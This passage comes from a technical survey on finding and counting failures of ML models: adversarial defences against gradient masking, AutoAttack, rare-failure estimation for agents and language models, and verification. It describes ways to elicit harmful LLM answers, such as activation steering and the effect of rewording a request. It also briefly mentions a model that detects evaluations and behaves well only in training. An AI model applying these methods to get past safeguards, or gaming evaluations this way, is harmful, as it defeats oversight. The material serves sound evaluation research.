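The small network's output happens to be flat over a quarter of the square, and a defence can make it flat over the whole square. For example, if a developer rounds y to two decimal places, the output becomes a staircase with zero slope on every step, so gradient search cannot move from almost any starting point. This hides the failures from gradient search but removes none of them, and the largest output is still 2.

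Researchers call this gradient masking. In this case, the tester can get around it by calculating the gradient from the unrounded network and checking the result on the rounded one. The search from (0.2, 0.1) then reaches 2 in two steps, as before.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) turned this idea into a general technique in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Where a defence contains a step with no useful slope, such as compressing the image before classifying it, they replace that step with a smooth approximation when they calculate the gradient, but otherwise run the defence unchanged. If a defence adds randomness, the gradient from one run is mostly noise, so they average it over many runs. Other defences process the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. For these, they suggest rewriting the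 search in terms of other variables to bypass the chain.

### Defences that fell

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially.

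Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind reached similar conclusions at about the same time, using different attacks. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between its true worst-case error and the error measured using the attack. One of their examples is a defence that passes each image through a learned denoiser before classifying it. It had won a competition against more than 100 attacks, all designed without knowledge of the defence. Its developers had also tested it on adversarial images made for the undefended classifier, and Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy on such images. When they ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, accuracy fell to 0%.

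The table gives results from these studies and from Tramèr and colleagues. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. A limit of 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Defence | Data and limit per pixel | Accuracy under earlier attack | Accuracy under stronger attack | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
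| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Learned denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all units | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The two results for PixelDefend are good evidence that the defence itself was weak, because one group approximated the gradient and the other used no gradients, yet both measured almost the same accuracy. The earlier figures of 46% and 75% differ so much partly because they come from different attacks.

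Adversarial training remained effective against attacks in both 2018 studies. This method trains the network to correctly classify images that PGD generates during training. The version both groups tested kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Uesato and colleagues also attacked their copy with SPSA, which left 51% accuracy. For only 0.2% of images, SPSA succeeded and PGD failed. They describe this result as "far from conclusive", but it suggests that masked gradients do not explain the 47%.

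However, adversarial training depends on the attack it uses. One of the nine ICLR defences replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros and trained the network against an attack designed for that format. Its developers reported 80% accuracy, but the network had learned to resist only a weak attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% they measured for adversarial training without the new format.

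### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included one. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, even though the developers of most had already tested them with adaptive attacks. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defences fail in general, but they did not leave out any that survived.

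The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss changes in sudden jumps and its gradient is useless to an attacker, as the designers intended. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 random perturbations of the image at each of 100 steps. This smoothed out the jumps and reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%.

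Another defence looked for adversarial images by adding random noise and checking whether the scores changed unusually. Its developers claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks. PGD is easy to catch this way because it makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an image whose scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks with one source of noise and 10% with ten. Once the search also took the noise into account, the detector caught none.

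Some of the weaknesses were almost trivial. One defence seemed strong because its final step calculated log(exp(y)), which equals y mathematically but makes the gradients numerically unstable on a computer. Removing the step broke the defence. Another defence gave random answers and misclassified even unaltered images 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

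The thirteen attacks used only known tools, and no single strategy would have worked against every defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The developers had tested their defences against adaptive attacks, but often ones that had worked against an earlier defence.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients may be masked:

1. A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
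2. An attack that uses only the network's outputs does better than one that uses its weights.
3. An attack with no limit on the change does not succeed every time.
4. Random sampling finds failures that gradient search misses.
5. Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.

A search that works properly should show none of these signs. On the small network, a tester who started only from (−0.5, 0) would notice the fourth sign after a few random guesses. But the absence of all five proves little. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that treating the list as a sufficient test had become a trend, although the list does not cover every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said that the list was incomplete.

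### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2019 the record was poor enough for Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, to write that others quickly show most papers proposing defences to be incorrect. Their paper offered guidelines for better evaluations. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong, and proposed a fixed test that needs no tuning. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn:

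- PGD with an automatic step size, for 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same search with a different loss, aimed at each of nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and may run the network 5,000 times per image.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Combining attacks can be much stronger than using any one alone. If one attack makes the model misclassify 30 out of 100 images and another makes it misclassify a different 30, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but together they give 40%.

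The automatic version of PGD starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best value has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. In the loop around the spike, only every other step raises the output, so this rule would halve the step size of 0.04 and reach the peak.

The second loss deals with a form of masking that developers can cause without noticing. Suppose a classifier gives three classes scores of 3, 1 and 0, with the correct class first. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the classifier's answers, but it brings the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero. Croce and Hein therefore divide the gap between the correct class and the best wrong class by the gap between the highest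 and third-highest scores. The loss is the negative of this ratio, so in the example it is −2/3 both before and after the multiplication.

In Croce and Hein's comparison of attacks on 43 models, the choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. Standard PGD with the cross-entropy loss gave an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. The automatic step size alone lowered this to 54.00%, the new loss alone to 50.47%, and the two together to 48.53%. Croce and Hein also ran the full AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models. Even so, they present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not a definitive one.

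*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to submitted models. It excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, those that use randomness, and those that run an optimisation loop while classifying, because no standard attack is reliable against them. Part of the ranking's reliability therefore comes from leaving out models that AutoAttack handles badly.

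RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy found by any other attack, and it flags a model if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have run. RobustBench added the flag because of a model, apparently another version of the k-winners-take-all defence, whose developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 starts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%. AutoAttack had corrected most of the overstatement, but its figure was still more than twice the one from the longer search.

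*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models at a limit of 8/255 uses a method called MeanSparse and has 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. (A figure caption in the paper puts the top of the range at 64%, which conflicts with the text.) The best result on an early version of the leaderboard was 66.56%, so robustness has improved, but the best model still misclassifies almost a quarter of the test images under AutoAttack, including those it gets wrong without an attack. The newest of the 98 entries dates from 2024. Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The ten most robust average 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier.

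It is hard to say how much AutoAttack still overstates robustness. A further attack lowered the figures for the top three models on the early leaderboard by 0.06 points or less. RobustBench lists the same number as both the AutoAttack result and the best known result for five neighbouring models lower down a later version. This could mean that AutoAttack finds nearly everything, or that nobody has tried very hard to beat it on those models. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy alone, so an attack designed for MeanSparse could lower the 75.28%. We think AutoAttack's fixed ensemble is probably close to the truth for ordinary adversarially trained networks and much less reliable for new designs, where developers most need a reliable test.

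Automation can improve the ensemble somewhat. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a method that automatically selects combinations of AutoAttack's component attacks. The method chooses among known attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues say that inventing a loss for an unfamiliar defence requires a person. A fixed set of attacks can likewise understate the failures of a language model's safeguards, because developers may have tuned the safeguards to that set.

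### What an unsuccessful search supports

Athalye and colleagues ask developers to make specific, testable claims, such as 90% accuracy within a limit of 0.031 against an attacker with full access to the model. This is a good claim to test, but an unsuccessful search cannot establish it, because the claim covers every attack that such an attacker might try. The search supports only a statement that names the attack, the number of steps and restarts, and the region searched.

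The search budget needs to be large because a real attacker can keep searching after the tester stops. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence is no more robust if it merely raises the time needed to find an adversarial example from one second to ten. The search also provides evidence only about the region it covers. Croce and colleagues note that resistance to small pixel changes is necessary but not sufficient for safety, and a search limited to pixel changes of at most 8/255 provides no evidence about a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign.

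A clean result is more reassuring when the search was more likely to find a failure if one existed. Suppose a tester initially thinks a model is as likely to have failures as not. On the small network, one random start with steps of 0.5 has a 75% chance of finding a violation of the limit of 1.5. If a search with that chance finds nothing, the probability that the model has failures falls from 50% to 20%. On the network with the spike, only about 6% of random starts lead to a violation of the limit of 2.5. If a search with that chance finds nothing, the probability falls only from 50% to 48%.

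Nobody knows this chance for a real model, but testers can check whether it is hopelessly low. They can run the same attack on an undefended model, where it should succeed easily, or enlarge the region until failures are certain to exist. If the attack still finds no failures, the attack is faulty. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking before any test whether the planned search would find adversarial inputs if the model had them. A search that relies on gradients clearly would not find them if the defence removes the gradient.

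On the MeanSparse model, AutoAttack at its standard budget found no failure within 8/255 for 75.28% of the test images. Some of those images may still have adversarial examples within that distance. The remaining 24.72% are confirmed failures, because the model misclassifies 6.4% of the test images without any change and AutoAttack found a counterexample for another 18.32%.

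## How are rare failures of agents and language models found and counted?

Gradient search works on an image classifier because the loss changes a little with every small change to the image. When a test records only whether a robot fell, the result does not change gradually in this way. If the robot falls once in 110,000 runs, the results do not show which of the other runs came close to a fall. Testers of such an agent, or of a language model that misbehaves very rarely, need another way to find failures. They usually also want to know how often failures happen, which they cannot learn from a single counterexample.

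### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) studies how to find and count rare failures, using two kinds of agent in simulators. One drives a car around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. The other controls a humanoid body that starts in a random standing posture and fails if its head drops below a fixed height. The tester chooses the track or starting posture, but the rest of the run involves some chance, so the same choice can lead to a failure on one run and not on the next.

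An obvious plan is to train a second network to predict which starts lead to failure. But the finished humanoid agent failed only once in about 110,000 runs, and its entire training had taken about 300,000. A set of test runs as long as the training would contain about three failures, far too few to learn from. The agent had failed much more often while it was still learning, however, and the training data included those failures. Uesato and colleagues therefore proceeded as follows:

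1. From the training data, take the start of each run, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a network to estimate the probability of failure from the start and the stage.
3. Draw a batch of random starts, and run the finished agent only from the one with the highest estimate.
4. Repeat with a new batch until the agent fails.

The search doesn't pick the start with the highest estimate overall, because that estimate could be wrong and the tester would then repeat the same mistake on every run. Since each batch comes from the usual distribution of starts, any failure found could also happen to the agent without an attacker.

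The table gives medians over five agents of each kind.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to first failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to first failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Time to first failure, random starts | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to first failure, guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

Even including the predictor's training time, the guided search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. By the zero-failure bound, a tester using random starts would need about 330,000 runs of the humanoid for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is more runs than the agent's entire training took.

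A simpler method is to rerun the starts that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure, far fewer than with random starts but far more than with the predictor. One of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle all of those starts, so rerunning them found no failures, although the agent still failed from other starts.

### When the finished agent fails differently

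The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues explain this with an idealised case in which the probability of failure is a product,

f(start, agent) = g(start) · h(agent),

so that some starts are harder than others for every agent, and some agents are weaker than others on every start. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the finished one, each run of it provides 1,000 times as many examples from which to learn g. The predictor may badly misjudge h for the finished agent, but this does no harm to the search, since it changes all the estimates by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

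The product formula never holds exactly, and the method can fail if the formula is a poor approximation. Suppose early versions of the humanoid fell when they started on one leg. The finished agent no longer does, but it falls when it starts in a deep crouch, which earlier versions handled well. The predictor would direct the tester to one-legged starts, and the agent would pass every test. The tester might then be more confident than after random testing, because the agent had passed what seemed to be the hardest cases.

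Uesato and colleagues accept that their method is insufficient in such a case. They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This keeps the tester from doing much worse than random testing, but random testing would probably miss the failures too. The assumption held well enough in two simulators, where the weaker agents were earlier stages of the same training run. It would be riskier for an agent that acquired a new skill at the end of training, because earlier versions lacked that skill and so could not reveal failures in using it.

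### Importance sampling

The guided search made the humanoid fail about once in 33 runs, but this isn't its failure rate, because the search chose the worst starts. Importance sampling corrects for such a choice. The tester draws starts from a distribution q that favours difficult ones, and gives each run a weight that cancels the effect:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ w(x_i) · c_i, with w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

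Here n is the number of runs, x_i is the start of run i, and c_i is 1 if the run failed and 0 otherwise. p(x) is how often start x normally occurs, and q(x) is how often the tester draws it. If the tester draws a start 50 times as often as it normally occurs, a failure from that start counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

Suppose that 1% of starts are hard, that the agent fails on one in 100 of these, and that it never fails on the others. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 ordinary runs have a 90% chance of containing no failure at all. Now suppose the tester draws hard starts half the time. Their weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. About 500 of the 1,000 runs begin from hard starts, and about five of them fail, so the estimate is

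5 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0001,

which is the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need 50,000 runs to produce five failures. Five failures still give only a rough figure, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 2.3 in 10,000.

The estimate is unbiased (its average over many repetitions equals the true rate) as long as q gives some chance to every start that can fail. Uesato and colleagues show that individual estimates scatter least when q(x) is proportional to p(x) · √f(x), where f(x) is the true probability of failure from start x. Suppose the easy starts fail one time in a million instead of never. The hard starts then get a weight of 0.01 × √0.01 = 0.001 and the easy ones 0.99 × √0.000001 = 0.00099, so the tester should draw each kind about half the time. Nobody knows f exactly, so Uesato and colleagues use the predictor's estimate of it.

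A single estimate can be far from the true rate even when the method is unbiased. Suppose there is a second kind of hard start, which the predictor misclassifies as easy. It makes up another 1% of all starts, and the agent also fails on one in 100 of them. The true rate is now 2 in 10,000. In 1,000 runs, the tester draws only about five starts of the second kind, and there is a 95% chance that the agent fails on none of them. The estimate is then about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. In the other 5% of cases, a failure with a weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about ten times the true rate. The average over many estimates is correct, but a tester who makes only one will probably get one that is too low, with nothing in the data to suggest it.

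Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs each method needed for a 95% chance of an estimate within a factor of three of the true failure rate. The driving agent needed 750 runs with the predictor and 11,000 without it, and the humanoid needed 15,000 and 510,000. These reductions, by factors of 14 and 34, are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because a search can stop after one failure but an accurate estimate requires sampling every common kind. To establish the true rates for comparison, the researchers ran the agents 5 million and 20 million times, which is feasible only in a simulator.

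The estimates also help developers choose between agents. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. After 500,000 random test runs, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. Guided testing selected a version that failed less than a third as often as the one chosen with random testing.

### Failures that have no natural frequency

Importance sampling requires p, the normal frequency of each start. For the maze-navigating agents, p comes from the program that generates the mazes. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues ask whether such a distribution contains biases that cause agents to fail in certain cases despite performing well on average. Kohli and colleagues report that the agents' failure probability stayed high even after the researchers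 removed many walls from the mazes found by an adversarial search. The complexity of those mazes therefore did not cause the failures.

The generator almost never produces these mazes, so their importance weights are close to zero and they add almost nothing to the failure rate. That is reassuring only if the agent will always work in mazes from the same generator. In real buildings, layouts with few walls could easily be the usual case.

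In the board game Go, an opponent chooses the situations, so the moves of ordinary players are a poor guide to p. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The opponent's main strategy leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which the opponent then captures. This attack can beat KataGo even at 10 million visits per move (roughly the number of positions it examines), so searching further ahead does not reliably correct the mistake. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to play the strategy without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs, which shows that the weakness is not limited to one network.

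KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version, at 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024 the developers added positions from that attacker too. The researchers then trained a new attacker that creates a larger, oblong ring, and it won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, at 65,536 visits per move. The original attack had won more often against an undefended KataGo, so the extra training made the attack harder but did not remove the weakness. A human player can easily handle the positions these attacks create.

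The 56% is one attacker's success rate, and another attacker might win more often. The figure doesn't measure how often KataGo makes this mistake against ordinary players, who have no reason to aim for such positions.

### The same prompt, thousands of times

A language model normally chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities it calculates. The same prompt can therefore lead to a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, without any attempt to trick them. Each model first gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable token, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

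| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even from a perfectly safe model. The judge's error rate on harmless answers must be well below one in 10,000 for Phi-4 and Olmo, since their totals are much lower than 63%, but it could differ for other models. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

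Sampling 10,000 answers to each request takes more than 3 million answers per model. To reduce this number, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, with a deliberately unsafe version of the same model as q. They create this version by activation steering. They average the model's internal activity over harmful examples and over harmless ones, take the difference, and add a multiple of it to the model's activity as it writes. The steered model produces harmful answers much more often. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one, and compute both probabilities from the models.

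These weights can become very uneven. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences accumulate. If steering makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the weight is 1/1.1^100, or about 1/14,000, while a single answer that steering makes less likely can outweigh thousands of others. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models and switch back to the original after the first few tokens. The weight then stops changing because each later token's two probabilities are the same.

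The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples produced no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about smaller probabilities. The paper nevertheless lists estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by ordinary sampling.

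Another experiment shows that the estimate for one wording of a request can reveal little about how a model will respond to other wordings. The researchers had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million. When the question asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently", the estimate rose to 19%. This was the worst of the 25 versions, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the versions with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner.

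### Random prompts and one rare token

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studin the reverse case, in which the prompts are random and the model always chooses the most probable token. Wu and Hilton wanted to estimate how often a random prompt makes the model produce one particular token. The models had only one, two or four layers, so they could measure the true probabilities by running each model 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of prompt. They selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs. With so few runs, random sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero.

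Two of the methods use importance sampling. They use gradients to find prompts that raise the target token's score, then weight the results. One method chooses each token in the prompt independently, while the other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

Importance sampling still requires finding a prompt that produces the token. Wu and Hilton's third method avoids this by using the list of numbers from which the model calculates its final scores. The method splits each list into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, including parts from different prompts. This turns 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. If the token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual one time in 10,000, the sample would contain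 six or seven unusual examples of each part. That is enough to estimate a joint probability of 1 in 100 million, provided the parts are independent. Butler and Finelli objected to the same assumption of independence for separately written programs.

A simple baseline treats the gap between the target's score and the highest score as normally distributed. The table gives Wu and Hilton's average squared errors as factors, assuming natural logarithms. A factor of 5 means estimates were typically five times too high or too low.

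| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 14.0 |
| Normal distribution | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Recombined parts | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling performed best, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't need to find an example. They consider a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can work backwards from an output to an input. Finding a prompt that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random. Developers could also use such an estimate in training, adjusting the model to reduce the estimated probability of a bad output without first finding a prompt that causes it.

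The table shows errors after a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted using the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They tested the same methods on the same models without the correction. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no example and estimated their probability as zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

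Their own method divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many internal states of the model and keeps those in which the target token comes closest to having the highest score. From these it generates new states that are at least as close, and it repeats this until the target token has the highest score. If one in ten states survives each of eight rounds, the estimate is 0.1^8, or 1 in 100 million. The new states come from a fitted statistical distribution instead of real prompts, so a poor fit can make the estimate inaccurate. This caused some severe underestimates on prompts made of hexadecimal characters.

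Which method is better depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. The new method did better than recombination when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, except for a near tie on the two-layer model under one of the two measures. Wu and Hilton's main measure is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high, so recombination does better under this measure because it tends to overestimate. For a catastrophic failure, overestimating somewhat is safer than underestimating, as Parulekar and Liu also suggest, although a tester still needs to know roughly how much too high the estimate is.

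All these experiments concern a single token from a very small model. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one token could filter it out. The results may not carry over to more important failures, which involve long answers or actions.

### Forecasting from a small sample

A developer may test 1,000 prompts before a release and then receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast from the test prompts how bad the worst prompt after release will be. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then measure how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows.

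Jones and colleagues' forecast assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^-6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^-4. The negative logarithm has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to about 2.67 and then about 1.78, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is 10^-1.78, or about 1.7%, even though no prompt in the test exceeded 0.01%. They fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so one or two unusual prompts can change the forecast considerably.

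They tested the method on several Claude models, using 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

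The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. Underestimates matter most because they make a release look safer than it is. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce the word more than half the time.

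Angell and colleagues apply similar reasoning to their reworded requests and report accurate predictions. Their test was easier because they measured 30% of the prompts and predicted the worst case among the other 70%, a set only 2.3 times as large. They also split the prompts at random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both sets.

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and the prompts a model receives in use come from the same source. They did not study what happens when the sources differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. A forecast based on earlier prompts can account for a larger number of similar prompts, but not for a new kind of attack.

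### Ten failures in 122 runs

For an agent that carries out long tasks, an evaluator can always fall back on counting. Suppose that an agent takes an action nobody has sanctioned in 10 out of 122 test runs. The observed rate r is 8.2%. A standard 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(r + z²/2n ± z · √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with n = 122 and z = 1.96. It runs from 4.5% to 14.4%.

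The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the evaluator ran 12 tasks about ten times each and all ten failures occurred on the same task, the evidence is closer to one failing task out of 12, which gives an interval of 1.5% to 35%.

Even with 122 separate tasks, the interval applies only to the failure rate under test conditions. Evaluators often choose tasks that give an agent a chance to overstep its instructions. Uesato and colleagues similarly chose difficult starts, but they could correct for this because they could draw starts from the normal distribution and knew how they had altered it. An evaluator of a general-purpose agent rarely knows how often similar tasks arise in use, and so cannot calculate the weights. If an agent fails on 8.2% of the test tasks and behaves well on all other kinds, its failure rate in use is about 0.008% when tasks like those in the test make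 up one in 1,000 of those it receives, and about 0.8% when they make up one in ten.

The rate in use could also be higher than in the test, because the agent might have more tools or less supervision. Wu and Hilton discuss a harder case, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is still in training and behaves well only during training. If an agent could recognise an evaluation in the same way, more runs of the same test would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the rate in use.

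## Why not simply check every possible input and output?

Trying every possible input would amount to a proof, but learned models have far too many of them. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose a specification covers every image in which each pixel is the same as in the original, one grey level darker or one level lighter. The number of such images is

3^784 ≈ 10^374.

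A pixel that is already fully black or white has only two options, but even 2^784 is about 10^236. A computer that had checked a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^35. Wu and Hilton used 4.3 billion runs to measure rare tokens, which would be enough for an image of 20 pixels. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, and if each can change by up to two levels in either direction, there are 5^3072, or about 10^2147, possible images. Kohli and colleagues call enumeration intractable because of the "astronomical number of choices for the input perturbation".

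A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^100, or about 10^470, different 100-token prompts. Most of them are gibberish, but even ten plausible tokens at each position would allow 10^100 prompts. If the answer is also 100 tokens long, there are about 10^940 possible pairs of prompt and answer.

Listing the possible outputs is sometimes easy; a digit classifier, for example, has only ten labels. But the list doesn't show which of those labels the classifier assigns to inputs in the region.

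### Grids and the gaps between their points

When the inputs are real numbers, such as distances or speeds, there are infinitely many, so they cannot all be checked. Computers store such numbers with limited precision, so the count is finite, but it is rarely small enough to check them all. The common 32-bit format has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1. The small network with two inputs therefore has about 4.5 × 10^18 possible input pairs, and checking them at a billion per second would take 144 years.

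A tester could instead check a grid of evenly spaced points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Each of the prototype's networks has five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, so a grid of 1.5 million points would allow only about 17 values for each input. Katz and colleagues point out that faulty behaviour could still exist between the tested points.

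A grid can prove something if the tester also knows how fast the output can change. Suppose that changing every input by at most δ never changes the output by more than L · δ. The smallest such L is the network's Lipschitz constant. If neighbouring grid points are s apart, every point in the region is within s/2 of a grid point, so

largest output ≤ largest output on the grid + L · s/2.

For the small network, L is 2. A grid with s = 0.4 has 36 points, and the largest output on it is 2. The true maximum is therefore at most 2 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4, which proves the limit of 2.5. The network with the added spike rises more steeply, with L = 22. Its largest output on the same grid is also 2, but the bound is 6.4, which is too high to be useful. With s = 0.05, the largest output on the grid is 2.8 and the bound is 3.35. This proves the limit of 3.5, but it requires checking 1,681 points.

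L has to come from the weights, since both networks have the same values on the coarse grid. The method also becomes infeasible as the number of input variables grows. For a 784-pixel digit image, a grid with only two values per pixel has 2^784 points.

### Counting the network's own cases

There are infinitely many inputs, but a ReLU network has only finitely many patterns of ReLUs that are on (passing their sums along) and off (returning zero). For all inputs that produce the same pattern, the network computes a single weighted sum plus a constant, so it is piecewise linear.

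The small network has two ReLUs and so four patterns. The diagonals of the square separate them.

| h1 | h2 | Part of the square | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right-hand triangle | 2 · x1 | 2 |
| on | off | top triangle | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | bottom triangle | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | left-hand triangle | 0 | 0 |

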